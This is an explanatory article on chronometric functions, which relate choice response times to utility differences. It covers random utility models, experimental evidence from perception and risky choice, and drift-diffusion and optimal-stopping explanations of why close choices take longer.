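# Chronometric functions: how the difference in utility between two options relates to the time taken to choose

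## What is a chronometric function?

A chronometric function relates the time a person takes to choose between two options to the difference in value that the options have for that person. The function is decreasing, so the larger the difference, the faster the choice. Someone who loves coffee and dislikes tea chooses between them faster than someone who likes both about equally. Psychologists have measured such functions for decades in tasks with a right answer, like saying which of two numbers is larger. Economists became interested later because response times can carry information about preferences, which can't be observed directly.

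Response time, written t, is the time from the presentation of two options to the choice of one. The "difference in value" is the difference between the two options' utilities.

### Utility and utility differences

A utility is a number that represents how much a person values an option. Suppose a customer's utilities are 2.5 for coffee, 2 for tea and 0 for tap water. Economists interpret such numbers in two ways. Under ordinal utility, only the ranking has meaning, so 100, 2 and 0 would describe the customer just as well, even though the gap between coffee and tea has grown from 0.5 to 98. Under cardinal utility, the relative sizes of the gaps have meaning too. We can still double all the numbers or add ten to each, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, because the gap between coffee and tea remains a quarter of the gap between tea and water.

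A chronometric function requires cardinal utility because its input is the size of the utility difference between two options. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) point out in *Revealed strength of preference* that we can't tell from a single choice how strongly a person prefers the chosen option or how likely they are to choose it again. Response times are continuous, and they often fall as the preference gets stronger.

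*Response Time and Utility* (Echenique and Saito, 2017) analyzes the best case for inferring utilities from response times, in which there is no noise. Each choice of x over y takes a fixed time, and a decreasing function converts that time into u(x) − u(y). If the set of options is rich enough (which requires infinitely many of them), the choices and times together determine the utilities up to scale and origin, so the utilities are cardinal. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive factor leaves the choices and times unchanged if the function is multiplied by the same factor. The paper also covers the opposite case, where time increases with the utility difference. A person who knows how much is at stake, but not which option is better, might well hurry when the stakes are small.

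### Noisy choice and random utility

People who face the same pair of options repeatedly often choose differently. A model in which utilities are fixed and people always choose the option with the higher utility cannot explain this. The usual solution is the random utility model, in which utilities contain noise and the person chooses whichever option has the higher utility on that occasion. The economist Daniel McFadden, who turned the idea into a practical statistical tool, recalled in Access Magazine that he drew on work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce.

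Call coffee x and tea y. The customer's underlying utility difference is u(x) − u(y), which is 0.5 here. On any given morning some noise ε comes on top, and the sum is the realised utility difference:

v = u(x) − u(y) + ε

The customer orders coffee if v is positive and tea if v is negative. On Monday the noise is +1.5, so v is 2 and the customer orders coffee. On Tuesday the noise is −0.7, so v is −0.2 and the customer orders tea, despite still preferring coffee on average.

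The noise represents different things in different applications. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) mention errors in perceiving the options, tastes that fluctuate from day to day, and, in population data, differences between people. Their formal definition requires only that the realised difference equal the underlying difference on average, that swapping the names of the two options flip its sign and change nothing else, and that the range of values it can take have no gaps. The noise can differ between pairs of options, which allows for pairs like coffee against coffee with a free biscuit, where one option is so plainly better that hardly anyone gets it wrong, however small the difference in utility.

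For a given pair, G is the cumulative distribution function of v, so G(a) is the probability that v is at most a. The customer orders tea when v is below zero, so the probability of tea is G(0) and the probability of coffee is 1 − G(0).

### How often and how fast

A chronometric function describes how long a person takes to choose between two options, whichever one they pick, as a function of the difference in utility. Choices get faster as the difference grows. People also pick the better option more often when the difference is larger, and the psychometric function describes that relationship.

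Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy*, plotted accuracy and response time side by side, using data that Roitman and Shadlen had collected from two rhesus monkeys. A monkey watched a cloud of dots, some of which drifted together to the left or right while the others moved at random. When it was ready, it reported the direction by moving its eyes to one of two targets. When no dots moved together, the monkeys were right half the time, as expected from guessing, and took longest to respond. As the proportion of dots moving together increased, accuracy rose to nearly perfect and mean response time fell towards a minimum. Part of that minimum is the time needed to see the dots and move the eyes, not to decide.

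Judgments about dots have a right answer and the experimenter controls the strength of the evidence, but in a choice between coffee and tea, the better option is the one with the higher underlying utility, which must first be estimated. Mosteller and Nogee did this for gambles in 1951. They took the bets that a person accepted about half the time as signs of indifference and used them to build a utility scale. In the remaining bets, people did not always choose the option with the higher estimated utility, but they chose it more often when the difference was larger, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues recount.

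Standard random utility models include the psychometric function. Logit, probably the most familiar of them, has Fechnerian noise, meaning that the noise distribution is symmetric around its mean and the same for every pair of options. If the noise has unit scale, the probability of ordering coffee is 52% when coffee's underlying advantage is 0.1, 62% at 0.5, 73% at 1 and 88% at 2.

Without symmetry, "the better option" is ambiguous, because the option people choose more often may not be the one with the higher average utility. Suppose tea is ahead by about 1 on nine mornings in ten, and coffee is ahead by about 12 on the tenth. Coffee has the higher utility on average, by roughly 0.3, but the customer still orders tea nine times out of ten. We can't detect this mismatch from choice frequencies alone.

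### The definition

Random utility models have nothing like this for time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues supplied it by adding a third ingredient to the utilities and the noise, a function r that takes the size of the realised difference, |v|, and returns the response time, r(|v|). They ask four things of it:

- r is continuous, so a tiny change in the difference never makes the time jump.
- r is strictly decreasing wherever it is positive.
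- r(v) tends to infinity as v tends to zero.
- r(v) tends to zero as v tends to infinity.

The simplest example is r(v) = 1/v. The units are arbitrary, but seconds will do.

| Realised difference v | Response time r(v) = 1/v |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 |

Choice time changes most when the difference in utility is small. Reducing the difference from 2 to 1 adds half a second to the customer's choice, while reducing it from 0.5 to 0.1 adds eight seconds.

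The words "wherever it is positive" allow functions that reach zero at some finite utility difference and stay there. Such functions arise when one derives r from a drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries. The two limits let the model produce any response time, however long or short. Real choices always take some time, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say that a lower or upper bound on response time would be easy to add. They left it out to keep the notation simple.

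Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer published the model three years later in the *Journal of Political Economy*, as *Time Will Tell* (2021). The definition seems not to have changed. *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, by Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, applies the journal article's method to gambles and states the same four conditions on r, adding only a requirement that the noise be symmetric.

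The third condition, the divergence requirement, is part of the standard definition but is not essential to the idea of a chronometric function. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) keeps the function continuous and decreasing in the size of the difference but gives it a finite slowest time, reached when the difference is exactly zero. It also allows a fastest time above zero and lets the function have a different shape on each side, so a customer could choose coffee faster than tea at the same distance from indifference. In this framework, v does not have to be a difference between two utilities. It can be what a shopper would pay for a product minus its price, or the quality of a paper that an editor has to accept or reject.

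### Which difference sets the time?

The function r takes the realised difference as its input, although the underlying difference would also have been a natural choice. In experiments, people more or less plot the underlying difference, using the strength of the dots or an estimated utility difference, against the average time. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) takes a similar approach in its theory, where expected response times are short when the difference between the values of two options is large.

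If response time depended only on the underlying difference, every order would take exactly two seconds, coffee or tea, because the customer's underlying difference is 0.5 every morning and r(v) = 1/v. In real data, response times vary a great deal from one occasion to the next. Adding noise to the time itself, unrelated to the noise in utility, would make the times vary, but in the same way whichever drink the customer ordered, because nothing in the model connects the time noise to the choice. Measured response times, however, do differ depending on which option the person chose.

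Using the realised difference avoids both problems with a single source of randomness. The customer chose coffee in half a second on Monday, when v was 2, and tea in five seconds on Tuesday, when v was −0.2. The same draw of noise determines both the choice and the time taken, so the two are random and related. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prefer this version because it assumes less, and they show that their main results still hold when the times include a second, independent source of noise.

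The assumption that choice time follows the noisy difference in utility is more natural for some kinds of noise than for others. If tastes fluctuate, or if the choices come from different people, the difference really is larger on some occasions than on others, so it makes sense for the time to follow it. If the noise is in perception, it is less obvious why a misjudged difference should affect the time as a real one does, and the argument has to rely on models of how evidence accumulates.

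### From utility differences to observed times

Over many mornings, an observer can record how often the customer orders coffee and how long each order takes, but cannot observe v. F(t) is the share of coffee orders that take at most t seconds. The model connects F to G and r.

The customer orders coffee when v is positive, which has probability 1 − G(0). A coffee order takes at most t seconds when r(v) ≤ t. Since r is decreasing, a short time means a large difference, so this is the same as saying that v is at least r⁻¹(t), where r⁻¹ is the inverse chronometric function: it takes a response time back to the size of the difference that produces it. The probability that v is at least r⁻¹(t) is 1 − G(r⁻¹(t)). Dividing by the probability of ordering coffee in the first place gives

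F(t) = [1 − G(r⁻¹(t))] / [1 − G(0)]

Tea orders correspond to negative values of v, so one takes at most t seconds only if v is at or below −r⁻¹(t). The share of tea orders that take at most t seconds is therefore G(−r⁻¹(t)) / G(0).

Because of the limits on r, r⁻¹(t) shrinks to zero as t grows, and F(t) approaches 1, so every coffee order ends eventually. As t shrinks to zero, the same limits mean that r⁻¹(t) either grows without bound or reaches a difference so large that it never occurs. In either case, F(t) goes to 0.

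With the same underlying difference of 0.5 and logit noise of unit scale, the customer orders coffee 62% of the time. If r(v) = 1/v, then r⁻¹(t) = 1/t, so the customer chooses coffee by t = 1 when v is at least 1, which has probability 0.378. Dividing this by 0.622, the probability of ordering coffee at all, gives 0.61, the share of coffee orders made by t = 1.

| Time t | Share of coffee orders done by t | Share of tea orders done by t |
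|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Tea, the worse drink for this customer, also takes longer to choose, even though r is the same for both drinks. The customer chooses tea only when the noise outweighs coffee's advantage. It usually does so by a small margin, so |v| is small and the choice is slow. If the two drinks had been equally good on average, the two columns would have been identical, because the noise is symmetric.

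The same example shows how much r can differ from the kind of curve that Palmer and colleagues plotted. When the two drinks are equal on average, r at the underlying difference is infinite, but the median order takes only 0.91 seconds because the noise nearly always pushes v some way from zero. The median falls to 0.74 seconds when the underlying difference is 1, and to 0.48 seconds when it is 2. The curve therefore slopes down gently from a finite height at zero, even though r diverges there. So a finite typical time for evenly matched options is not evidence against a function that diverges.

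Multiplying both sides of the formula by 1 − G(0) shows that the share of all mornings that end in a coffee order within t seconds, which is observable, equals 1 − G(r⁻¹(t)). Choices alone give the value of G only at zero, while adding response times gives a whole curve that combines G and r⁻¹. Benkert and colleagues conclude that an analyst who knew r exactly could recover the entire distribution of v, and that one who knows only that r is decreasing can still establish the properties of the distribution that no monotone stretching of the scale would change.

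## What is the evidence that close choices take longer?

Researchers have timed people comparing shades of grey, digits, colours and gambles, and have studied how long journal editors and eBay sellers take to decide. Close decisions tend to take longer in all these settings. The studies differ mainly in how the researcher knows which decisions are close. An instrument can measure the difference between two greys, but the difference between two gambles depends on who is choosing, so the researcher has to estimate it.

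### Judgments with a correct answer

In one of the earliest studies, *The time of perception as a measure of differences in intensity*, Cattell (1902) timed himself and one other observer as they judged which of two grey squares was brighter. A falling screen uncovered the squares, and the observer responded with the left or right hand. Each time in the table comes from 100 measurements and includes the hand movement. The greys are labelled by the percentage of light they reflect, so white is 100 and black is 0.

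| Greys compared | Gap | Cattell (ms) | Other observer (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 100 | 231 | 243 |
| 100 and 50 | 50 | 282 | 283 |
| 50 and 0 | 50 | 240 | 246 |
| 100 and 75 | 25 | 311 | 317 |
| 75 and 50 | 25 | 274 | 293 |
| 50 and 25 | 25 | 268 | 285 |
| 25 and 0 | 25 | 239 | 263 |

When one of the squares was white, Cattell's time rose from 231 to 282 to 311 milliseconds as the gap shrank from 100 points to 50 to 25. He put the probable error of each figure at one or two milliseconds, so the increases are too large to be due to chance.

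Cattell did not respond equally fast to equal gaps in brightness, though. He needed 311 milliseconds for a gap of 25 points at the bright end of the scale but only 239 at the dark end, hardly more than for white against black. This is probably because people are better at telling dark greys apart. When Cattell and eight others sorted 211 shades by brightness, their errors averaged about 5.4 points among the lightest greys and 1.2 among the darkest. Response time therefore seems to depend on the perceived difference rather than the physical one. Cattell hoped to measure sensation by treating two differences as equal if people took equally long to notice them.

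Benkert and colleagues list Kellogg's *The Time of Judgment in Psychometric Measures* (1931) among the other studies that found the effect with an objective stimulus.

Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, found that adults took longer to tell which of two digits was larger when the digits were closer in value, as they do with greys, even though they made almost no errors. This is more surprising for digits because they are symbols, and the symbol 5 doesn't look any more like 6 than like 9. If people had memorized the answer for every pair, there would be no reason for 5 and 6 to take longer than 2 and 9. If they counted the steps from one digit to the other, 2 and 9 should take longer.

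The times also fitted an equation that Welford had proposed for comparisons of physical quantities. If L is the larger number and S the smaller, the time is a constant plus an amount proportional to log(L/(L − S)). The logarithm is 0.25 for 2 and 9, and 1.79 for 5 and 6. It also depends on the size of the digits, rising from 0.69 for 1 and 2 to 2.20 for 8 and 9. So a gap of one takes longer to judge between large digits than between small ones, just as a gap of 25 points took Cattell longer between light greys than between dark ones.

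In later experiments, people compared two-digit numbers with a fixed standard, and again they responded faster the further the number was from the standard. When the standard was 55 or 66, response times also changed abruptly at the edges of the standard's decade, but they did not when it was 65.

Adults almost never make mistakes when comparing two digits, so their answers alone would suggest that all pairs are equally easy. Although the psychometric function is almost flat, the chronometric function still shows that closer digits take longer to compare.

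### Choices between colours

Even when the stimulus is physical, the difference that affects how long people take can vary from person to person. Cattell noted that people with normal colour vision take about as long to tell red from green as yellow from blue, while people with red-green colour blindness take much longer to tell red from green. Measuring the light alone would not explain this.

Tastes cannot be measured outside the person, so one solution is to ask people to rate the options. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Dashiell did this for colours in 1937 and found that people chose more slowly and less consistently between colours they liked about equally.

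Another solution is to infer the difference in utility from the choices themselves. If someone picks one option over another nine times in ten, the difference is presumably larger than if they pick it six times in ten. Petrusic and Jamieson (1978), in *Relation between probability of preferential choice and time to choose changes*, used this measure in two experiments with 18 men. The time for initial choices fell steadily as the overall choice probability rose. The relationship changed with practice, perhaps because people who have seen a pair before can remember their last answer instead of comparing the options again.

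### Choices about money

Economists usually estimate utilities by fitting a model to a person's choices. The model has a formula for utility with one or two unknown numbers, such as how much the person dislikes risk or waiting, and the researcher finds the values that best explain the choices.

Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2008), in *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times*, studied choices between a sum of money now and another sum some days later. A common model for such choices is hyperbolic discounting. In its simplest form, a payment of Y dollars in D days is worth Y/(1 + kD) dollars now, where k measures the person's impatience. For someone with k = 0.01, $60 in 50 days is worth $40 now, so that person would value the payment and $40 in cash equally. For someone more patient, with k = 0.002, the later payment is worth almost $55 now, so the choice is easy. The first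 person should therefore take longer to choose than the second.

In a paper published the following year, the team estimated utilities using a hyperbolic model with logit noise and found that response times fell as the difference in utility grew. More surprisingly, the 2008 paper reported that estimates of impatience from response times alone were nearly identical to those from the choices, which would be very unlikely if response times were unrelated to the differences in value.

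*Stochastic Choice and the Allocation of Cognitive Effort* (Moffatt, 2005) found that people took longer over risky choices when they were closer to indifference. Moffatt estimated each person's aversion to risk and used it to calculate how close they were to indifference in each problem. Moffatt interpreted the extra time as mental effort. The model of decision time also included the problem's complexity, the money at stake and the person's experience so far, because complicated problems can take longer and people speed up with experience.

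### The circularity problem

None of these studies of preference observed utility directly. The researchers had to get it from ratings or choices, and both have problems.

Ratings are a crude measure of utility. A person who rates two snacks seven out of ten may still clearly prefer one of them, and two people who like a snack equally may rate it differently.

The evidence from choices has a subtler problem, because random utility models assume that choices become more random as the options get closer in utility. When a researcher fits such a model, two options get similar utilities if the person's choices between them look random. If the researcher then plots the same choices against the differences in fitted utility, the choices will look more random near zero, whatever the data were like.

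Plotting choices against utilities estimated from those same choices can be misleading. In one simulation, 93 imaginary participants with no preferences each accepted or rejected 170 bets at random, as if tossing a coin. When the researchers fitted a standard model and plotted the choices against the estimated differences in utility, they got the smooth S-shaped curve expected from people with real preferences and some noise. When they estimated the utilities from half of the choices and plotted the other half, the curve disappeared.

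Response times are less exposed to this problem than choices are. A model fitted only to choices never uses the times, so if the times were random, plotting them against the estimated differences in utility would give a flat line. But lapses in attention can still distort the plot. If someone loses concentration, takes five seconds over a bet and then picks the option they like less, that choice would be unlikely under a large difference in utility, so including it shrinks the estimated difference. The slow response then appears closer to zero on the plot, partly because of the same lapse that made it slow. The problem is worse if the researcher fits a model to choices and times together. A drift-diffusion model, for example, already assumes that close choices are slower, so a good fit to one dataset is weak evidence for that assumption.

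The remedy is to estimate utilities from one set of choices and measure response times in another. A lapse in a timed choice then can't affect the estimated utility difference for that choice. Mosteller and Nogee had taken a similar precaution with choice frequencies by checking their utility scale against bets they had not used to build it.

### Testing response times on new choices

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani have used this remedy for decisions under risk. They report that when the difference in expected utility is small, new choices take longer and contradict the estimated preferences more often.

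In one experiment, 96 students bet on cards from a red deck and a black deck, each numbered 1 to 10. In each of 170 rounds, the participant saw one red card, two black cards and a prize, and could pay 10 cents to bet that the next black card would be higher than the red one. Suppose the red card is an 8 and the black cards are a 2 and a 4. Of the eight black cards left, only the 9 and the 10 win, so the chance of winning is one in four and a prize of 40 cents would make the bet fair. If the prize is only 24 cents, the bet loses money on average, and only someone who enjoys risk should take it.

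This design separates three kinds of closeness that usually go together:

- The expected utilities of betting and passing can be close, which depends on the person's attitude to risk.
- The expected values can be close, meaning the average amounts of money, which are the same for everyone.
- The numbers on the cards can be close. This makes no difference to the payoff, because a black 7 loses to a red 8 just as surely as a black 2 does.

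The researchers excluded three participants who did not understand the task, which left 93 people and 15,810 decisions. They estimated each person's attitude to risk from the odd-numbered rounds and used it to calculate the differences in expected utility in the even-numbered rounds, then did the reverse.

The average decision took about two seconds. Response times formed an upside-down U when plotted against the expected utility of betting minus that of passing. People were slow when the two utilities were nearly equal and faster when either option was clearly better. About 27% of choices went against the estimated utilities. This share was close to half when the difference was near zero and fell almost to nothing when the difference was large.

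Expected value predicted response times much less well than expected utility did. Response times had no clear relationship with the difference in expected value (p = 0.39), and in the simplest regression people even took longer when that difference was larger. This is surprising because most participants were only slightly averse to risk, so the two measures were close. If people had merely been reacting to a visible feature of the bet, such as a generous prize, expected value should have predicted their times about as well as expected utility did.

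The difference between the numbers on the cards had a smaller effect. It did not predict response times on its own, but after the researchers controlled for expected utility, people were somewhat faster when the numbers were further apart. So part of the response time may come from comparing the digits, as in Moyer and Landauer's experiment, even though the distance between them did not affect the payoff.

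The analysis also controlled for each person's general speed, measured by how quickly they pressed the space bar to move to the next round. The results held up when the researchers used a different utility function, applied the noise to the attitude to risk instead of to the utilities, or replaced the utilities with the sure amounts of money that people would find as good as the options.

Splitting the data guards against one-off lapses, but not against features of a bet that are the same every time. If a certain layout of cards is confusing, people will be slow and inconsistent in both halves of the data, and the bet will look like a close choice even if it isn't.

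### Preference reversals

If close choices are slow, anything that happens mainly in close choices should be slow too. Preference reversals allow a test of this. When offered one lottery with a good chance of a small prize and another with a small chance of a big prize, many people choose the first but put a higher price on the second.

Noise could explain this. Suppose people evaluate the lotteries anew each time, and noise makes them rank the worse lottery higher 38% of the time, both when they choose and when they set prices. A reversal happens when exactly one of the two rankings is wrong, so the choice is wrong in half of all reversals. When there is no reversal, the rankings are either both right or both wrong, and the choice is wrong only 27% of the time. Wrong choices tend to be slow, like the tea orders in the coffee example, so choices in reversals should be slower on average. Reversals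 are also more common when the lotteries are close in value, which strengthens the effect.

Alós-Ferrer and co-authors tested this prediction in *Preference reversals* (2016). Participants showed the usual pattern of reversals, and choices involved in reversals took significantly longer than others.

Noise alone can't explain why one type of reversal is so much more common than the other. The proposed explanation is that people overprice long shots. Because prices and prizes are both amounts of money, people who have to name a price may focus too much on the prize and too little on the odds.

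Overpricing also helps to explain why, among choices without a reversal, their participants were slower when they chose the long shot. Because long shots get inflated prices, someone who chooses the safer lottery and also prices it higher probably thinks it is much better, and so chooses quickly. Someone who chooses the long shot and prices it higher may prefer it only slightly, and so take longer.

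The slow reversals are better evidence about response times than about noise. If people overpriced every long shot by the same amount, with no noise at all, reversals would still happen only in close choices, where the safer lottery was better by less than that amount.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

There is less field evidence, and it is more recent. Benkert and colleagues describe three examples. Card and colleagues (2024) found that journal editors take longer over a submission when its quality makes the decision a close one. Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich (2025) found that the time eBay sellers take to answer an offer depends systematically on how valuable the offer seems to them. In an online survey, Liu and Netzer (2023) found that people who answered faster also felt more strongly about their answers.

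These are real decisions, and some matter a great deal to the people involved. But response times are harder to interpret outside the laboratory. An eBay seller may take six hours to respond because the offer arrived at night. If such delays are unrelated to the offer, they only add noise. But if sellers open the most promising offers first, for example, they will seem more decisive about good offers than they are.

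### The shape of the curve

When the difference is already large, increasing it has little effect on the time taken. Cattell took 240 milliseconds to tell a mid-grey from black and 231 to tell white from black, although the second difference is twice the first. As with the monkeys, much of this time was presumably spent seeing and moving rather than deciding.

The curve gets steeper as the difference shrinks. In Cattell's comparisons with white, reducing the gap from 100 points to 50 added about 1 millisecond per point for Cattell and 0.8 for the other observer. Reducing it from 50 to 25 added about 1.2 milliseconds per point for Cattell and 1.4 for the other observer.

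It is less clear how long choices take when the difference is close to zero. Cattell's smallest gap was 25 points, more than four times the average sorting error among the lightest greys, so none of his comparisons were really close. In Welford's equation, the time goes to infinity as the two numbers become equal, but experiments with digits can't test this because two different digits are always at least one apart.

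Other experiments included differences at or near zero. In the experiment with monkeys described earlier, some displays had no dots moving together, and in the card experiment some bets had almost the same expected utility as passing. In both experiments the average time rose to a finite peak. The peak in the card experiment was rounded, as the upside-down U implies.

As the coffee example showed, a chronometric function can still diverge when the curve plotted against the underlying difference has a finite peak. The rounding of that peak also doesn't mean that r flattens out near zero. If the noise is smooth and symmetric and the average time is finite, the averaged curve must be level where the underlying difference is zero, whatever the shape of r.

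For example, take r(v) = 1/√v, which goes to infinity at zero, and the same logit noise as in the coffee example.

| Underlying difference | Average response time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 0.94 |

The average falls by 0.14 between 0 and 1 and by 0.27 between 1 and 2, so the curve flattens near zero, even though r is steepest there.

Average choice times do provide some evidence about how fast r can grow. With r(v) = 1/v, the function from the coffee example, the median time is finite but the average is infinite, because realised differences very close to zero are too common. As an experiment collected more data, the average would keep jumping upwards whenever an extremely slow choice turned up. Stable averages therefore count against a function that rises as steeply as 1/v, unless something cuts the longest choices short, such as a time limit or a participant who gets bored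 and picks at random. They are compatible with functions that rise to infinity more slowly, such as 1/√v or Welford's logarithm, and with the finite slowest time that Benkert and colleagues assume.

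## Why would choosing between nearly equal options take longer?

From an economic point of view, people seem to spend too much time on choices where little is at stake. The customer whose utilities are 2.5 for coffee, 2 for tea and 0 for water loses 0.5 by ordering tea instead of coffee, and 2.5 by ordering water instead of coffee. The second loss is five times as large, yet the customer chooses faster between coffee and water than between coffee and tea. Krajbich, Oud and Fehr (2014), in *Benefits of Neuroeconomic Modeling*, found that people consistently spend inefficient amounts of time on choices where they are close to indifferent. The extreme case is Buridan's ass, the donkey in an old philosophical puzzle that starves between two identical bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

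The usual explanation is that people don't know the difference in advance. A customer who already knew that coffee and tea were almost equally good could toss a coin, but most of the effort of choosing goes into finding that out. As Alós-Ferrer and colleagues put it, discovering that one is indifferent takes longer than recognizing a clear preference.

Small differences are harder to detect because it takes more measurements to distinguish them from random error. Suppose someone weighs two parcels on a shaky scale, and each reading is off by about 10 grams. If the parcels differ by 50 grams, one reading of each is enough. If they differ by 1 gram, it takes hundreds of readings for the errors to average out. Halving the difference quadruples the number of readings needed for the same accuracy, and if the parcels are equal, no number of readings is enough to reach it.

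### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model applies this reasoning to decisions. Psychologists first used it for judgments with a right answer, and researchers later extended it to choices between snacks, gambles and payments at different dates. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Drift Diffusion Model*, it has spread in neuroscience because brain activity recorded just before a decision resembles noisy evidence building up to a threshold.

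For coffee and tea, the model works like this:

- The evidence, Z, starts at zero, which favours neither drink.
- Z moves by μ per second on average. This is the drift, and for choices based on taste, researchers usually set it equal to the underlying utility difference, u(x) − u(y).
- Noise of strength σ pushes Z up and down along the way. It might come from uncertain memories, or from thinking about the taste first and the price later.
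- The customer orders coffee if Z reaches the upper boundary, B, and tea if it reaches the lower boundary, −B, first.

In symbols, Z(t) = μt + σW(t), where W is Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time. Two formulas give the probability of coffee and the average time:

P(coffee) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2μB/σ²))

mean decision time = (B/μ) tanh(μB/σ²)

The first formula comes from pairing each path that ends at B with its mirror image, which ends at −B after the same time. The path to B is exp(2μB/σ²) times as likely as its mirror image, however long it takes, so this ratio is also the odds of choosing coffee.

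The second formula uses the fact that Z moves at μ per second on average, which means that the mean time is the average final position divided by μ. The final position is either B or −B, and with the probabilities above it averages B tanh(μB/σ²). (The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows.)

When the drift μ is zero, we can find the mean time from the square of Z, since we can't divide by μ. Z² grows by σ² per second on average and has to equal B² when the choice is made, so the mean time is B²/σ².

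| Drift μ | Probability of the better option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (equal options) | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 0.25 |

These figures assume that B and σ are both 1. The choice between coffee and tea has a drift of 0.5, which falls between the first two rows. The customer orders coffee 73% of the time and takes 0.92 seconds on average to choose.

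Without noise, Z would move in a straight line and reach the boundary after B/μ seconds. This time goes to infinity as the drift goes to zero, so the donkey would starve. With noise, Z eventually reaches a boundary even if the drift is zero. The average time is then one second, and fewer than three choices in a thousand take longer than five seconds. This finite average is compatible with the divergence requirement, as in the earlier examples.

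The boundary B represents caution. When the drift is 1, doubling B from 1 to 2 raises the customer's chance of picking the better option from 88% to 98%. It also doubles the mean time from 0.25 to 0.5 seconds when the drift is 4, but quadruples it from 1 to 4 seconds when the drift is zero. So a cautious person spends most of the extra time on close choices, where it helps least.

### When to stop thinking

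With fixed boundaries, the customer needs as much evidence to choose after a minute of thought as after a second. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, show that whether this is sensible depends on what the customer knows beforehand. They assume that the customer wants to maximize the value of the chosen option minus a fixed amount for each second of thinking.

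Suppose the customer knows that one drink is better by exactly 0.5, but not which one. If Z is still near zero after a long time, the drinks can't be equally good, so noise must have hidden the difference. The customer knows no more about which drink is better than at the start and should require the same amount of evidence as before, so fixed boundaries are optimal in this case.

Suppose the customer doesn't know the size of the difference either. If Z is near zero after a long time, the drinks are probably about equally good. More thought would take time and gain little, so the customer should pick one. The optimal boundaries therefore narrow over time, eventually to zero.

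Another reason for the boundaries to narrow is that the customer learns less from each second of thought than from the one before. If the initial uncertainty and the noise both have unit size, the variance of the customer's estimate of each utility is 1/(1 + t) after t seconds. The first second reduces the variance from 1 to 0.5, and the tenth only from 0.1 to about 0.09.

Tajima, Drugowitsch and Pouget (2016) also derived narrowing boundaries in *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making*. They use the example of a diner choosing between two lunch menus, who at each moment can order the menu that currently seems better or keep reading. Reading on might change the diner's mind, but it also means missing the waiter again. The diner should order as soon as the expected benefit of reading on no longer outweighs that drawback.

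This partly resolves the puzzle. Time spent on two nearly equal menus is wasted in hindsight, but the diner couldn't have known that at the start. *The allocation of time in decision-making* (Chabris, Laibson and colleagues, 2009) derives the usual pattern from a model in which people start with noisy estimates of value, improve them by thinking and allocate their time optimally. Such people should spend less time on choices with a large gap in value. In an experiment where people made 27 choices between payments at different dates, the model explained 54% of the variance in average decision time.

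People may still think for too long. Krajbich, Oud and Fehr found that a simple intervention could make their participants better off. In a later experiment, researchers cut people off when a decision took too long, which improved how they allocated their time. If people already stopped at the best moment, a time limit could only have hurt them.

Tajima and colleagues suggest that some people are slow because they have learned the wrong beliefs about how good the options usually are. They also point out that many experiments give people little reason to hurry. If participants make a fixed number of choices with no time limit, they may lose almost nothing by choosing slowly. If they instead have a fixed amount of time to make as many choices as they can, every second spent on one choice delays the next reward. The boundaries should then narrow faster, especially when the options are good on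 average.

The optimal boundaries also depend on what people are choosing between. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki expect people to spend longer choosing between two houses than between two lunches with the same difference in utility, because people start out more uncertain about the values of houses. So a chronometric function estimated from choices between lunches could be badly wrong for houses.

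### Why slow choices are less accurate

In many experiments, slow choices are more often wrong than fast ones, even though people who think for longer have more information.

Narrowing boundaries can explain why slower choices are less accurate. The comparison of mirror-image paths still works if the boundary changes over time, as long as both sides move together. If the customer decides at time t, when the boundary is b(t), the odds of having picked the better drink are exp(2μb(t)/σ²). These odds fall over time as the boundary narrows, whereas a fixed boundary would keep them the same for fast and slow choices.

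Fudenberg and colleagues approximate the optimal boundary by 1/(g + ht), where g and h are constants that depend on the cost of time, the noise and the initial uncertainty. The table shows the results when g, h, the drift and σ are all 1.

| Time of choice | Boundary | Probability that the choice is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 83% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 62% |
| 9 | 0.10 | 55% |

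After nine seconds, the customer accepts so little evidence that the choice is close to a coin toss.

When researchers pool choices between many pairs, accuracy can fall with decision time even if the boundaries are fixed, because most of the quick choices are easy. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki prove that if a person's beliefs about the options are correct on average and they stop optimally, accuracy never rises with decision time in the pooled data. It can rise for a single pair, because the optimal boundary sometimes widens a little before it narrows.

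People who choose quickly can make more mistakes than people who choose slowly, even though each person's own quick choices may be their best ones. Someone who finds thinking more burdensome will set narrower boundaries, and so choose faster and less accurately.

### Do people narrow their boundaries?

Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki reanalyzed an experiment in which 39 hungry people rated 70 foods and then made 100 choices between pairs of them. Afterwards, each participant had to stay and eat the food they had picked in one randomly selected choice. The researchers used the difference in ratings as the drift and estimated each person's boundary. The boundary narrowed significantly for all but three participants.

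The raw times were less clear. Only 12 people had a significant difference in average time between right and wrong choices, possibly because there were few wrong choices to compare. All 12 were faster when they were right. The estimates also depend on the strong assumption, explained in the previous section, that ratings can be treated as utilities.

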